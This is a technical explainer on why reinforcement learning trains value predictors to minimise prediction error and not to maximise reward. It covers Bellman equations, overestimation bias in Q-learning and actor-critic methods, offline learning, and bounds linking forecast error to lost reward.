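# Why reinforcement learning trains value predictors to reduce prediction error instead of maximising reward

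## What does a value predictor predict?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system learns how to act by trial and error. After each action the system receives a number called the reward, and training gradually changes its behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Researchers have used it to build programs that play backgammon, robots that walk and, more recently, language models that reason step by step.

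Many reinforcement learning systems contain a value predictor, a table or neural network that estimates how much reward will follow from a situation, or from a particular action in it. Although the system as a whole is meant to collect reward, the predictor is trained to be accurate. Its training treats an estimate that is two points too high as exactly as wrong as one that is two points too low, so it has no bias towards high estimates. The system pursues reward in a separate step, where it either picks the action with the highest estimate or uses the estimates to adjust a decision rule.

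### States, actions and returns

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process, which Sutton and Barto's textbook describes in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step, the system (textbooks say "agent") chooses an action based on its state, which is the information it has about its situation. The environment, which is everything outside the system, then produces a reward and a new state. The state must include every detail of the past that affects the future, so that the current state and action alone determine the probabilities of the next state and reward.

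The reward is always a single number, and the people who set the task decide how to calculate it. In chess, the natural choice is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw and for every position before the end. Sutton and Barto count the reward calculation as part of the environment, even when it runs inside a robot that is learning, because it defines the task and so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

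A small example task has two states, S and M, and no randomness. Each episode (one run from start to finish) begins at S, where the system can choose Left or Right. Left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Right gives a reward of 0 and leads to M, where the system can choose Go or Stop. Both end the episode, but Go gives a reward of 4 and Stop gives 0.

A system that looked only at the next reward would choose Left. The quantity that reinforcement learning tries to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones discounted:

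Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Rₜ₊₁ is the reward for the action at step t, and γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number that is at least 0 and less than 1. Each further step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. With γ = 0.9, Left has a return of 1. Right followed by Go has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, and Right followed by Stop has a return of 0.

Murphy's survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives two reasons for discounting. First, it keeps the sum of rewards finite when the interaction never ends. A reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. Second, it gives more weight to rewards that come soon. One can read γ as the chance that the interaction continues at each step, so 0.9 means a 10% risk that it ends. For tasks that are certain to end, both books also allow γ = 1. The choice of γ is part of the task and can change which action is best.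 For example, Right followed by Go has a return of 4γ, so it beats Left only if γ is above 0.25.

### Values belong to a policy

How much reward will follow from a state depends on what the system does next. The rule by which it chooses is its policy, written π, and for each state the policy gives a probability to each action. A value is the expected return under some policy, where "expected" has its statistical sense of an average weighted by probability. There are two versions:

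- Vπ(s), the state value, is the expected return from state s if the system follows π from there on.
- Qπ(s, a), the action value, is the expected return if the system first takes action a in state s, whatever π would have chosen, and follows π afterwards.

Suppose the policy is to toss a fair coin at S and again at M. Go is worth 4 and Stop is worth 0, so M is worth 2. Right is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and Left is worth 1, which makes S worth 1.4. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of its state, so Right has an advantage of 0.4 and Left has an advantage of −0.4.

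If only the behaviour at M changes, so that the system always chooses Stop there, the value of Right at S drops from 1.8 to 0 and Left becomes the better action. Right still gives no immediate reward and still leads to M. Its value changes because a value predictor predicts the reward that follows from taking an action and then following a particular policy. A prediction that was correct for one policy may therefore be wrong after the policy changes.

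A value is also a forecast of an average, which need not match any single outcome. If Go gave a reward of 8 half the time and 0 otherwise, its value would still be 4, even though no episode would return 4. A system can therefore learn values by following the policy, recording the return after each visit to a state, and keeping a running average. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* notes that these averages converge to the true values as the number of visits grows. They converge slowly when returns vary a lot, and the system can't record a return until the episode ends.

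### The Bellman equations

A faster route starts from a fact about returns. Everything after the first reward is just the return from the next step, discounted once:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γGₜ₊₁

Take the average of both sides, starting from state s and following π. The left side becomes Vπ(s), by definition. On the right, the average runs over the actions that the policy might pick and over the rewards r and next states s′ with which the environment might answer. Given that the next state is s′, the average of the remaining return Gₜ₊₁ is Vπ(s′), again by definition. The result is the Bellman equation:

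Vπ(s) = Σ π(a|s) p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γVπ(s′) ]

The sum runs over every a, s′ and r. The factor π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks a, and p(s′, r | s, a) is the probability that the environment then produces reward r and next state s′. The value of a state is the expected next reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. No reward follows the end of an episode, so the end has value 0. For the coin-tossing policy, the equation gives S a value of ½ × (1 + 0.9 × 0) + ½ × (0 + 0.9 × 2) = 1.4, as before.

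The same reasoning works for the best possible policy. In any finite problem at least one policy does as well as or better than every other from every state, and all such optimal policies share the same values, V∗ and Q∗. An optimal policy never picks an action that is worse than another on offer. The average over the policy's actions therefore turns into a maximum, and the policy itself drops out of the formula. This is the Bellman optimality equation, for states and for actions:

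V∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γV∗(s′) ]

Q∗(s, a) = Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q∗(s′, a′) ]

In the small task, one can solve it backwards, starting from M. At M, Go is worth 4 and Stop is worth 0, so the best value of M is 4. At S, Right is worth 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 and Left is worth 1, so the best value of S is 3.6.

| State and action | Reward | Value if a coin decides | Best value |
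|---|---|---|---|
| S, Left | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| S, Right | 0 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| M, Go | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| M, Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The system can choose an action using only the last column. It compares 3.6 with 1 and goes Right. Taking the action with the highest value is called greedy choice. To choose using state values, such as 3.6 for S, the system would also need to know what reward each action gives and where it leads. Q already contains that information, but it requires a longer table.

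The Bellman equations are useful for training because, in a finite problem with γ below 1, they have only one solution. A predictor that satisfies them at every state must therefore predict the true values, even though each equation covers only one step. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* uses the term Bellman error for the difference between the two sides of the equation.

Solving the equations exactly is rarely practical because it requires the exact probabilities p and a great deal of computation. Sutton and Barto give the example of backgammon, which has about 10²⁰ states and would have taken the fastest computers of their day thousands of years to solve. In practice, a system therefore learns approximate values from experience. It can store them in a table if the problem is small, but larger problems require a neural network that generalises from visited states to unvisited ones.

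### Reward, value and loss

Higher is better for both reward and value, but the two can differ widely. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* illustrates this with a system that moves around a grid of 25 squares and receives a reward of −1 whenever it bumps into the edge. Any move from square A gives a reward of 10 and takes the system to a square on the bottom edge. Any move from square B gives a reward of 5 and takes it to a square further from the edge. If the system moves at random, with a discount factor γ of 0.9, square A has a value of only 8.8, less than its immediate reward, because the system tends to bump into the edge afterwards. Square B has a value of 5.3, slightly more than its immediate reward. Under the best policy, the values of A and B are 24.4 and 19.4, although the rewards are unchanged.

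The loss, by contrast, measures how far an estimate is from the target, the number that training currently treats as correct. Suppose the predictor rates Right at 5 halfway through training. The system goes Right, receives 0 and arrives at M, where the predictor rates the best action at 4. The target for Right is then 0 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.6, so the estimate was 1.4 too high. The usual loss is the square of that gap, 1.96. The same step therefore has a reward of 0, a best value of 3.6 and a loss of 1.96.

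An estimate of 2.2 would have been 1.4 too low and would have produced the same loss, but the correction would have gone the other way. Under the rule that Poole and Mackworth state in their textbook section *Temporal Differences*, the prediction goes up if the new figure is higher than the old prediction and down if it is lower. As training goes on, the loss on this step shrinks towards 0, while Right still gives a reward of 0 and is still worth 3.6 to a system that plays well. The loss describes the current state of the predictor, and the environment never adds it to the reward or subtracts it. A predictor that rates Stop at 0 has no loss on that action, although Stop is the worst action at M.

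### Which methods contain a value predictor

Not all reinforcement learning methods have a value predictor. Konda and Tsitsiklis's *Actor-Critic Algorithms* sorts methods by whether they have an "actor", which is a policy with its own adjustable parameters, a "critic", which is a value predictor, or both.

Critic-only methods, now more often called value-based, learn only values. The best known is Q-learning. In *Q-Learning*, Watkins and Dayan (1992) describe the algorithm as successively improving its evaluations of particular actions in particular states. It doesn't train a separate policy, because choosing the action with the highest Q estimate in each state provides one. Konda and Tsitsiklis call critic-only methods indirect because they do not search among policies, and warn that a good approximation of the values may not yield a near-optimal policy.

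Actor-only methods, by contrast, estimate from experience how changing the policy's parameters would change the expected return, then move the parameters in the direction of improvement (the policy gradient). The classic example, REINFORCE, learns a policy but no values. Konda and Tsitsiklis's later paper, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, lists the drawbacks: the gradient estimates can vary widely, and each new estimate doesn't build on earlier ones.

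Actor-critic methods train a policy and a critic together, and use the critic's estimates to update the policy. The critic learns different functions in different algorithms. In Murphy's overview of common algorithms, A2C learns V, while DDPG and soft actor-critic learn Q.

The claim that reinforcement learning trains for accuracy and not for reward is therefore true only of value predictors. It fits Q-learning and the critic in an actor-critic method, but not the actor, whose parameters are adjusted to increase return. It doesn't apply to REINFORCE, which has no value predictor.

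The restriction matters because the training of language models has partly moved away from critics. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the actor-critic method that made reinforcement learning popular for language models, needs a value network roughly the size of the policy, according to *AMIR-GRPO* (2026). *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) counts four models that typically have to be held in memory at once: the policy, the critic, a frozen reference copy of the policy and a model that supplies the rewards. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, scores each one and compares each score with the group's average. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) places GRPO in a wider family of critic-free methods and notes that it is unusual in also dividing the difference from the average by the spread of the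 group's scores. In September 2026, *CRAFT* (2026) described GRPO as the de facto choice for training models to reason.

The critic may still be needed. *AMIR-GRPO* also lists a newer method for language models, VAPO, that returns to a value-centred design. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) cites evidence from standard reinforcement learning tasks that group averages over whole episodes are generally not enough to replace a critic, especially when the system must work out which of many earlier actions led to a reward.

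## Why not train the predictor to raise the reward directly?

The reward comes from the environment, and a value predictor affects it only through the choices the system makes from its forecasts. In the small task, Go gives a reward of 4 whether the predictor forecasts 4, 0 or 1,000, so training could raise that forecast without limit and the reward would stay the same.

Gradient methods also need a differentiable formula for the quantity being optimised, because they calculate how it would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. Squared error has such a formula, which contains only the prediction and a target. But rewards may come from a game program, a robot falling over or a person's rating, and the environment doesn't usually supply a formula relating the reward to the parameters.

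Even a formula for the reward would not be enough, because greedy choice changes in jumps. Suppose the system always chooses Go at M, and the predictor rates Left at 1 and Right at 0.5. The system goes Left and gets 1. If the estimate for Right rises to 0.6, the system still goes Left and still gets 1. Once the estimate passes 1, the system switches to Right and its return jumps to 3.6. On both sides of the jump the slope is zero, so the gradient gives no direction in which to move. (Policy-gradient methods avoid this by making the choice random, so that a small change in the parameters changes the probabilities a little.)

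One could still search by trial and error for parameters that lead to better choices, but the outputs would no longer be forecasts. Outputs of 7 for Left and 100 for Right lead to the same choice as 1 and 3.6, so the search would score both pairs equally. A network trained this way is a policy, and the system would still have no estimate of how much reward to expect.

### What happens if training raises the forecasts

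Applying gradient ascent to the forecast itself raises the forecast regardless of the reward it is meant to predict. Suppose a table has one entry for Left and one for Right, both starting at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The slope of an entry with respect to itself is always 1, so each update adds 0.1. After 1,000 updates each, both entries are 100, and they keep growing for as long as training continues. The true best values are 1 and 3.6, but the calculation never uses them. If the system had tried Left more often, Left would have the higher entry because it had received more updates.

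Maximising the reward plus the discounted next forecast instead doesn't help. The observed reward is a fixed number, so training can raise only the forecast. A network with a maximum output would push both the current and next forecasts to that maximum.

Training on the squared error makes each forecast settle near its target, because the corrections shrink as the forecast gets closer. The forecast for Left settles near 1 and the one for Right near 3.6, and the system then compares them to choose an action.

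This is why predicting value and choosing actions are separate steps. Liu's *Q-Learning and Value-Based RL* gives each its own formula. Training adjusts the predictor's parameters to minimise the squared error. The policy then selects the action with the highest estimated value, with those parameters fixed.

### Why the best forecast is the mean

"Accurate" needs a definition when the outcome is a matter of chance. Suppose an action pays 10 with probability 0.3 and otherwise 0, and then the episode ends. A forecast f has an expected squared error of

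0.3 × (10 − f)² + 0.7 × f² = (f − 3)² + 21

The first term on the right is zero when f is 3, the mean payment. The 21 is the variance of the payment, and training can't remove it because a single number can't match both 10 and 0. Even a perfect predictor would therefore have an average loss of 21 on this action.

The best forecast depends on the loss. With absolute error, the expected loss for any f between 0 and 10 is 0.3 × (10 − f) + 0.7 × f = 3 + 0.4f, which is smallest at f = 0. This is the median, since the payment is 0 more than half the time. More generally, the mean minimises expected squared error and the median minimises expected absolute error, and the two usually differ when the distribution is skewed (*Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions*, 2023). *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) found that academic forecasting papers used squared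 error most often, followed by absolute error.

Now let the system choose between this gamble and a sure payment of 2.

| Loss used in training | Forecast for the gamble | Forecast for the sure payment | Greedy choice | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 3 | 2 | Gamble | 3 |
| Absolute error | 0 | 2 | Sure payment | 2 |

Each predictor minimises its own measure of error, but only the one trained on squared error leads to the choice with the higher expected return. The goal of reinforcement learning is to maximise the average return, so the predictor has to forecast that average. The better action here also has the larger loss, since a forecast of 2 for the sure payment has no error.

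### How maximisation biases the forecasts

Q-learning doesn't fully separate forecasting from choosing. The target for an action includes the maximum of the predictor's own estimates for the next actions, all of which are a little wrong during training.

Suppose the next state has two actions, each worth 2, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. The four possible pairs of estimates are 3 and 3, 3 and 1, 1 and 3, and 1 and 1. The maximum is 3 in the first three cases and 1 in the last, so it averages 2.5. This is 0.5 too high, even though each estimate is right on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the target is 0.45 too high on average.

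Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this effect as a prime cause of failure when researchers combined Q-learning with neural networks. They assumed n equally good actions and independent errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, and derived an average overestimate of

γε(n − 1)/(n + 1)

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that is 0.3 for two actions, 0.6 for five and about 0.74 for ten. The bias is largest when the actions are equally good, and it vanishes when the best action is so much better than the others that errors can't change the order. At M in the small task, Go is worth 4 and Stop is worth 0. If errors never exceed 1, the maximum is always the estimate for Go, which is right on average.

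An inflated estimate then enters the targets for earlier states, so the bias can build up along a path. Discounting makes this worse on long paths, because the true values of neighbouring steps differ very little far from the goal, and a small overestimate can reverse their order. For a path of 60 steps with five actions at each and a reward of 1 at the goal, Thrun and Schwartz calculated that Q-learning can be expected to fail unless ε is below 0.00943, less than 1% of the reward. They derived that bound for a deliberately unfavourable case, but in their experiments with a simulated robot, one type of network often overestimated values by 10 or more, where the largest possible reward was 1.

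*Gradual Transition from Bellman Optimality Operator to Bellman Operator* (2025) isolates the effect of the maximum by adding random noise with an average of zero to the estimates used in targets. The learned values settled above the optimal ones when the targets took the maximum, but the noise had minimal effect when the targets averaged over the policy's actions. Learning was faster with the maximum, however, which is one reason to keep it despite the bias.

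Random rewards can cause the same problem even when the values are stored in a table, so no network adds errors. *ADDQ* (2025) proves a lower bound on the bias for a simple choice among several actions with random rewards. The bound grows with the spread of the rewards and shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the bound takes four times as many episodes.

In all these cases the predictor can fit its targets closely and still be wrong, because the targets themselves are too high.

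### Separating selection from evaluation

Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning in 2010 as a remedy. The system keeps two predictors and trains them on different experiences. It builds the first predictor's target by using the first to select the best next action and the second to evaluate that action. In the example with two actions worth 2, the first predictor tends to select an action that it overrates, but the second predictor's error on that action is independent and averages zero, so the target is right on average.

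When the actions differ in value, double Q-learning can underestimate the maximum value instead of overestimating it. The first predictor sometimes selects a worse action, and the second then estimates that action's lower value, so the average estimate is too low.

It was still unclear whether overestimation mattered in large problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) pointed out that overestimation need not do harm. Adding 5 to the estimates for both Left and Right leaves Right ahead by the same margin. The harm comes from uneven errors. If the estimate for Left is 3 too high and the estimate for Right is correct, Left appears to be worth 4 and beats Right's 3.6.

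They tested this on DQN (the deep Q-network), a neural-network version of Q-learning that had learned to play Atari video games from the screen image. DQN overestimated its values in all 49 games tested, although Thrun and Schwartz had expected little bias in games, where few moves are good. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, the estimates grew enormously and the scores dropped when the overestimation began. But in Pong, DQN played optimally despite slight overestimation.

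Their remedy, Double DQN, changes only the target. DQN already kept an older copy of its network for calculating targets, so Double DQN selects the next action with the current network and evaluates it with the older copy. On a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is a human tester's score, the median over the 49 games rose from 93.5% with DQN to 114.7% with Double DQN. Not every game improved, and in Centipede the score fell from 63% to 21%. Still, the comparison is good evidence that the bias had been lowering DQN's reward, because the two systems shared every other setting, and those settings had been tuned for DQN.

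### Actors that climb their critics

Taking a maximum requires comparing all the actions, which is easy with two but impractical when an action is a set of continuous numbers, such as the forces at a robot's joints. In an actor-critic method, the actor produces the action instead. In DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), the actor's parameters move in the direction that raises the critic's output. This maximises a predictor's output, but it avoids the runaway growth described earlier because the critic's parameters stay fixed during the actor's update, so only a different action can raise the output.

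The method works as long as the critic's slope points towards better actions. Suppose an action is a single number a, and its true value is 4 − (a − 1)², so the best action is 1, with a value of 4. Suppose the critic has instead learned 4.25 − (a − 1.5)². Its error is a − 1, so it is correct at the best action, too high for larger actions and too low for smaller ones. An actor trained to maximise this critic's output moves to 1.5, where the critic's output is 4.25 but the true value is 3.75. The critic's errors cancel out over actions spread evenly around the best one, but the actor moves to the side where they are positive.

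Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) proved a general version of this in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*. They compared a small actor update along the critic's slope with a hypothetical update along the slope of the true values. The critic's estimates are at least as high after the first update as after the second, but the true values are no higher. If the estimates aren't too low on average for the hypothetical actor, they must be too high, or at best exactly right, for the real one. The paper also compared the critic's estimates in DDPG with the returns that the policy obtained on two simulated walking tasks, and found clear overestimation in both.

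The errors can compound, because an overrated action becomes more likely under the policy and its inflated value then enters the targets for earlier states. In one test, Fujimoto and colleagues trained a critic for a policy that never changed, and the estimates converged at every setting they tried. When the policy was also learning from the critic, the estimates diverged if the copy of the critic used to compute targets was updated too quickly. The instability came from maximising over the predictions while learning them.

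Their algorithm, TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates in the target for both. This can make the values too low, but they argued that underestimation does less damage than overestimation, since the policy avoids underrated actions and so doesn't spread their errors. TD3 also updates the actor once for every two critic updates, to give the critic time to reduce its errors. Finally, it adds a little noise to the action used in the target, which smooths out narrow peaks in the critic's estimates. Without this smoothing, the actor could settle on an action that looks good only because of a local error.

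The average returns below show what happened when they removed the paired minimum and kept everything else.

| Simulated robot | TD3 | TD3 without the lower of two critics |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 |

The paired critics made a large difference on three robots and almost none on HalfCheetah, so the harm from overestimation depends on the task.

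An actor-critic system thus depends on the accuracy of its critic, even though only the actor is trained to maximise reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that learning from a critic makes the actor's updates less noisy than learning from whole returns, but any inaccuracy in the critic biases those updates.

### Learning from a fixed set of data

A system that keeps acting can correct an overrated action by trying it, receiving a disappointing reward and lowering the estimate. Offline reinforcement learning trains on a fixed record of past behaviour, so it cannot correct its estimates this way. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) explains that maximising over a learned Q can require estimates for actions far outside the training data, where training never directly reduces the errors. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement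 Learning* (2020) describes how a policy trained to maximise Q may drift towards unfamiliar actions whose values are overestimated. Some methods address this by keeping the policy close to the recorded behaviour. Conservative Q-learning instead adds a term to the critic's training that holds its estimates down.

Another method, implicit Q-learning, approximates the maximum over actions without needing values for actions outside the data. It trains Q on an ordinary squared error, but trains V on a squared error that counts more when V is below Q. Suppose the data contain Go and Stop equally often at M. An ordinary squared error would set V to 2, the mean of 4 and 0. If errors count four times as much when V is below Q as when it is above, V settles at 3.2, and a heavier weighting brings it closer to 4. Applying the same weighting to the gamble's payments would overrate the gamble, because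 it would favour lucky outcomes. Implicit Q-learning avoids this by first averaging over chance in Q and then applying the weighting only across actions.

Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, use a critic of this type and separate its role further from the policy's. They train the policy only to imitate the recorded behaviour, not to increase reward. When the system acts, it uses the critic's slope to adjust the policy's proposed action towards higher predicted value. The policy builds each action in stages from random noise, but the critic was trained only on finished actions. Using its slope on half-finished actions led to poor performance, so Zhou and colleagues estimate the finished action first and take the slope there. Their method beat earlier ones that optimise only at the time of acting, and was competitive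 with the best methods that train the policy for reward.

### Overestimation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have reduced overestimation but not eliminated it. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that Double DQN still overestimated in all but one of 57 Atari games. They attribute this to its second network, which is an older copy of the first and so shares many of its errors. Their algorithm trains two predictors, each evaluating the actions the other selects. It reduced overestimation in 42 of the 57 games and outperformed Double DQN in 47.

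TD3's paired critics are also still widely used in actor-critic algorithms, according to *A Tutorial* (2025), on the theory of offline reinforcement learning. *Mitigating Estimation Bias with Representation Learning in TD Error-Driven Regularization* (2025) notes that they can cause underestimation. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) tries to correct more moderately by lowering the target in proportion to the uncertainty in the critic's estimate.

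Some training methods make the bias worse by concentrating on the experiences with the largest prediction errors. *Collaborative Weighting with Pessimistic Critic for Mitigating Overestimation in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that such methods can't distinguish errors that training could correct from errors due to chance. In the gamble, even the correct forecast of 3 is off by 7 or 3 every time, so a method that concentrates on large errors would keep returning to this action even though there was nothing left to learn.

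Removing more of the bias doesn't always increase reward. When Nagarajan and colleagues gave their two predictors separate networks, overestimation fell so far that it often became underestimation, and the gain over Double DQN shrank from 31% to 23%. Training those networks on separate stores of experience reduced overestimation further but substantially lowered the scores, possibly because each network had less varied data. The remedy may not need to target the bias, since *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) found that periodically resetting all of a network's parameters often affected overestimation more than methods designed to reduce it.

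## Why is accurate prediction enough for choosing well?

The link between forecasts and choices is simplest when every episode lasts one step. The system receives some information, picks one action and gets a reward. Researchers call this problem a contextual bandit. One example is choosing which article to recommend to each visitor to a website.

Since no rewards come later, the value of an action is its average reward. A value predictor is then an ordinary regression model that predicts the reward from the information and the action. If its predictions equal the true averages, the action with the highest prediction also has the highest average reward.

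Small prediction errors can make the choice only slightly worse. Suppose every prediction is within 0.1 of the truth. In the worst case, the system overrates the action it picks by 0.1 and underrates the best action by 0.1, so the action it picks is worth at most 0.2 less than the best one.

The system also has to collect the data for the regression, and it sees a reward only for the action it takes. Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, proved that regression is enough even so, provided the system sometimes tries other actions. Their algorithm, SquareCB, works with any regression method that can update after each round. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and gives every other action a probability of

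1/(K + λ × shortfall)

Each action below the highest prediction is chosen with probability 1/(K + λ × shortfall), where K is the number of actions, λ is a setting, and the shortfall is how far the action's prediction lies below the highest one. With two actions and λ = 100, predictions of 0.8 and 0.5 give the lower action a probability of 1/32, or about 3%. Predictions of 0.80 and 0.79 give it 1/3. The system tries the lower action most often when the predictions are nearly tied, which is also when a wrong choice is likely to lose the least reward.

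For rewards between 0 and 1, the proof bounds the average reward lost per round by 2K/λ plus λ/4 times the average squared error of the predictions. With a suitable λ, the total reward lost over T rounds is, with high probability, at most roughly proportional to √(K × T × E), where E is how much the regression method's total squared error exceeds that of the best function it could have used. If E stays the same while the number of rounds quadruples, the bound on the average reward lost per round halves.

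This guarantee assumes that one of the available functions predicts the average rewards exactly. If the best function is off by up to ε, the loss per round grows by an amount proportional to ε√K. The regression method must also predict well on whatever sequence of actions the algorithm chooses, which is harder than fitting a fixed dataset. *Bypassing the Monster* (2020) notes that researchers know efficient methods of this kind only for specific types of function, and argues for a reduction to ordinary regression on fixed data.

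### Why greedy choice is not short-sighted

In longer tasks, a system that compares actions one step at a time may seem likely to miss better plans. With the true optimal values Q∗ it can't, because each value already includes all the later rewards. Let g be the policy that takes the action with the highest Q∗ in every state. The proof that g is optimal replaces an optimal policy with g one step at a time:

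1. Suppose the system follows g for one step from state s and then plays optimally. Its expected return is the highest Q∗ in s, which is V∗(s), the best possible value. The first greedy choice has cost nothing.
2. Suppose it follows g for two steps and then plays optimally. The second choice costs nothing either, for the same reason, so the expected return is still V∗(s).
3. The same holds for any number of steps n.
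4. Following g forever can differ from this only in the rewards after step n, which the discounting multiplies by γⁿ or less. As n grows, that difference shrinks to zero, so following g forever also has an expected return of V∗(s).

### Improving on the current policy

Q∗ is unknown during training, and in many methods the predictor estimates the values of the current policy π instead. Those values are still useful, because acting greedily on them never makes the policy worse. The highest Qπ in a state is at least as high as the average over the actions that π might pick, which is Vπ(s). One greedy choice followed by π is therefore at least as good as π alone. Each further greedy choice can't lower the expected return either, so acting greedily in every state is at least as good as following π.

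In the small task, Right has a value of 1.8 under the coin-toss policy, Left 1, Go 4 and Stop 0. Acting greedily on these values means taking Right and then Go, which raises the value of S from 1.4 to 3.6. The gain of 2.2 is the discounted sum of the new choices' advantages under the old policy. Right has an advantage of 0.4, and Go has an advantage of 2 one step later, which discounting reduces to 1.8.

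One greedy improvement may not produce an optimal policy. Suppose the policy always chooses Left at S and Stop at M. Right is then worth 0, so the greedy policy keeps Left at S but switches to Go at M. After the predictor learns the values of this new policy, Right is worth 3.6, and the next greedy policy switches to it. Alternating between learning a policy's values and acting greedily on them is called policy iteration. A finite problem has only finitely many policies that always pick the same action in the same state, so the improvements must eventually stop. At that point each state's value equals its highest action value, which is the Bellman optimality equation, so the policy is optimal.

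The guarantee holds only if the predictor gives the true value of every action, including actions the current policy never takes. For example, if it gave Left a value of 2 under the coin-tossing policy, a greedy policy would choose Left, and the value of S would fall from 1.4 to 1.

### How much reward errors can cost

Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, worked out how much such mistakes can cost. They built on an earlier result by Dimitri Bertsekas and extended it to Q-learning. Suppose every estimate Q̂ is within ε of the true Q∗, for every action in every state. In some state s the best action is a, but the system picks b because its estimate is at least as high. Then

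Q∗(s, b) ≥ Q̂(s, b) − ε ≥ Q̂(s, a) − ε ≥ Q∗(s, a) − 2ε

The choice costs at most 2ε if the system plays optimally afterwards. In fact it goes on choosing greedily and may lose more. Let L be the largest loss in expected return from any starting state. From that state, the system loses at most 2ε on its first choice and at most L from the next state on, discounted once. So

L ≤ 2ε + γL, and therefore L ≤ 2ε/(1 − γ)

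If the predictor estimates state values instead, the bound is 2γε/(1 − γ). The system calculates each action's value as the known expected reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state, so discounting shrinks the error from ε to γε before the system compares actions. The table shows both bounds for ε = 0.1, alongside the largest possible return when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

| γ | Largest possible return | Largest loss, action values | Largest loss, state values |
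|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 2 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 20 | 19.8 |

For action values, an error of 0.1 limits the loss to at most 20% of the largest return in both rows, but that error is 1% of the largest return in the first row and only 0.1% in the second. A system that looks further ahead therefore needs a smaller error, relative to the largest return, for the same guarantee.

The loss can reach the bound for action values. For example, a task might have one state and two actions, one that gives a reward of 0.2 each time it is chosen and one that gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the rewarded action has a value of 2. The other has a value of 1.8, since it delays the rewards by only one step. If the predictor assigns 1.9 to both, each estimate is off by 0.1 and the system may choose the unrewarded action. If it does so at every step, its return is 0 instead of 2.

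Singh and Yee also warned that a policy can lose little return and still fail at its task. If γ is 0.9 and the only reward is 1 for an action that reaches a goal on step 50, the best return is about 0.006, so a policy that never reaches the goal loses only that much. Heger (1996), in *The Loss from Imperfect Value Functions in Expectation-Based and Minimax-Based Tasks*, extended the analysis to minimax tasks, where the worst possible outcome counts instead of the average.

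### When errors make no difference

Accurate forecasts are sufficient for good choices but not necessary. In the small task, Right is worth 3.6 and Left is worth 1, a gap of 2.6, so Right still ranks higher if each estimate is off by less than 1.3. At M the gap is 4, so errors below 2 don't change the choice. If every estimate were off by up to 1.2, the Singh and Yee bound would allow a loss of 24 at γ = 0.9, but the actual loss would be zero.

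Farahmand (2011) used this in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning* to explain why systems often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. He calculated values for a chain of 500 states by repeatedly applying the Bellman optimality equation, with γ = 0.95. After k rounds, the largest error in the values had shrunk roughly in proportion to γᵏ, but the loss in return had shrunk roughly as γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its initial size and the loss to about 0.9%.

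If a system chooses between two actions and its prediction of each action's value is off by at most ε, it can choose the worse action only in states where the true values differ by at most 2ε. A wrong choice therefore loses at most 2ε in value. As ε falls, this maximum loss shrinks and wrong choices are possible in fewer states.

To make this precise, Farahmand assumed that the share of states with a gap between 0 and t is at most c × t^ζ, counting each state by how often an optimal policy visits it. A larger ζ (zeta) means that near-ties are rarer. The average loss is then at most

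C × 2ε × c(2ε)^ζ

The factor C accounts for discounting and the risk that a policy reaches states an optimal policy seldom visits. Halving the errors cuts the bound to a quarter when ζ is 1, but only halves it when ζ is 0, as in Singh and Yee's result. The proof covers tasks with two actions, and Farahmand left open how ζ depends on a task's rewards and transitions.

*Increasing the Action Gap* (2015) changes the Bellman update to widen the gap between the value of the best action and the values of the others. The best action stays the same, but the resulting values are no longer the true ones. In the small task, for example, lowering the value of Left from 1 to 0 would widen the gap to 3.6, and the agent would then still choose the best action with errors of up to 1.8 in each value.

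### Training for better decisions instead

If wrong forecasts can lead to the right choice, one might train the predictor on the quality of the choice. *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"* (Elmachtoub and Grigas, 2017) developed this idea for problems such as planning a delivery route, where a model predicts travel times and a separate program uses them to find the quickest route. In this example, the loss is the actual travel time of the chosen route minus that of the quickest one. Researchers now call this approach decision-focused learning.

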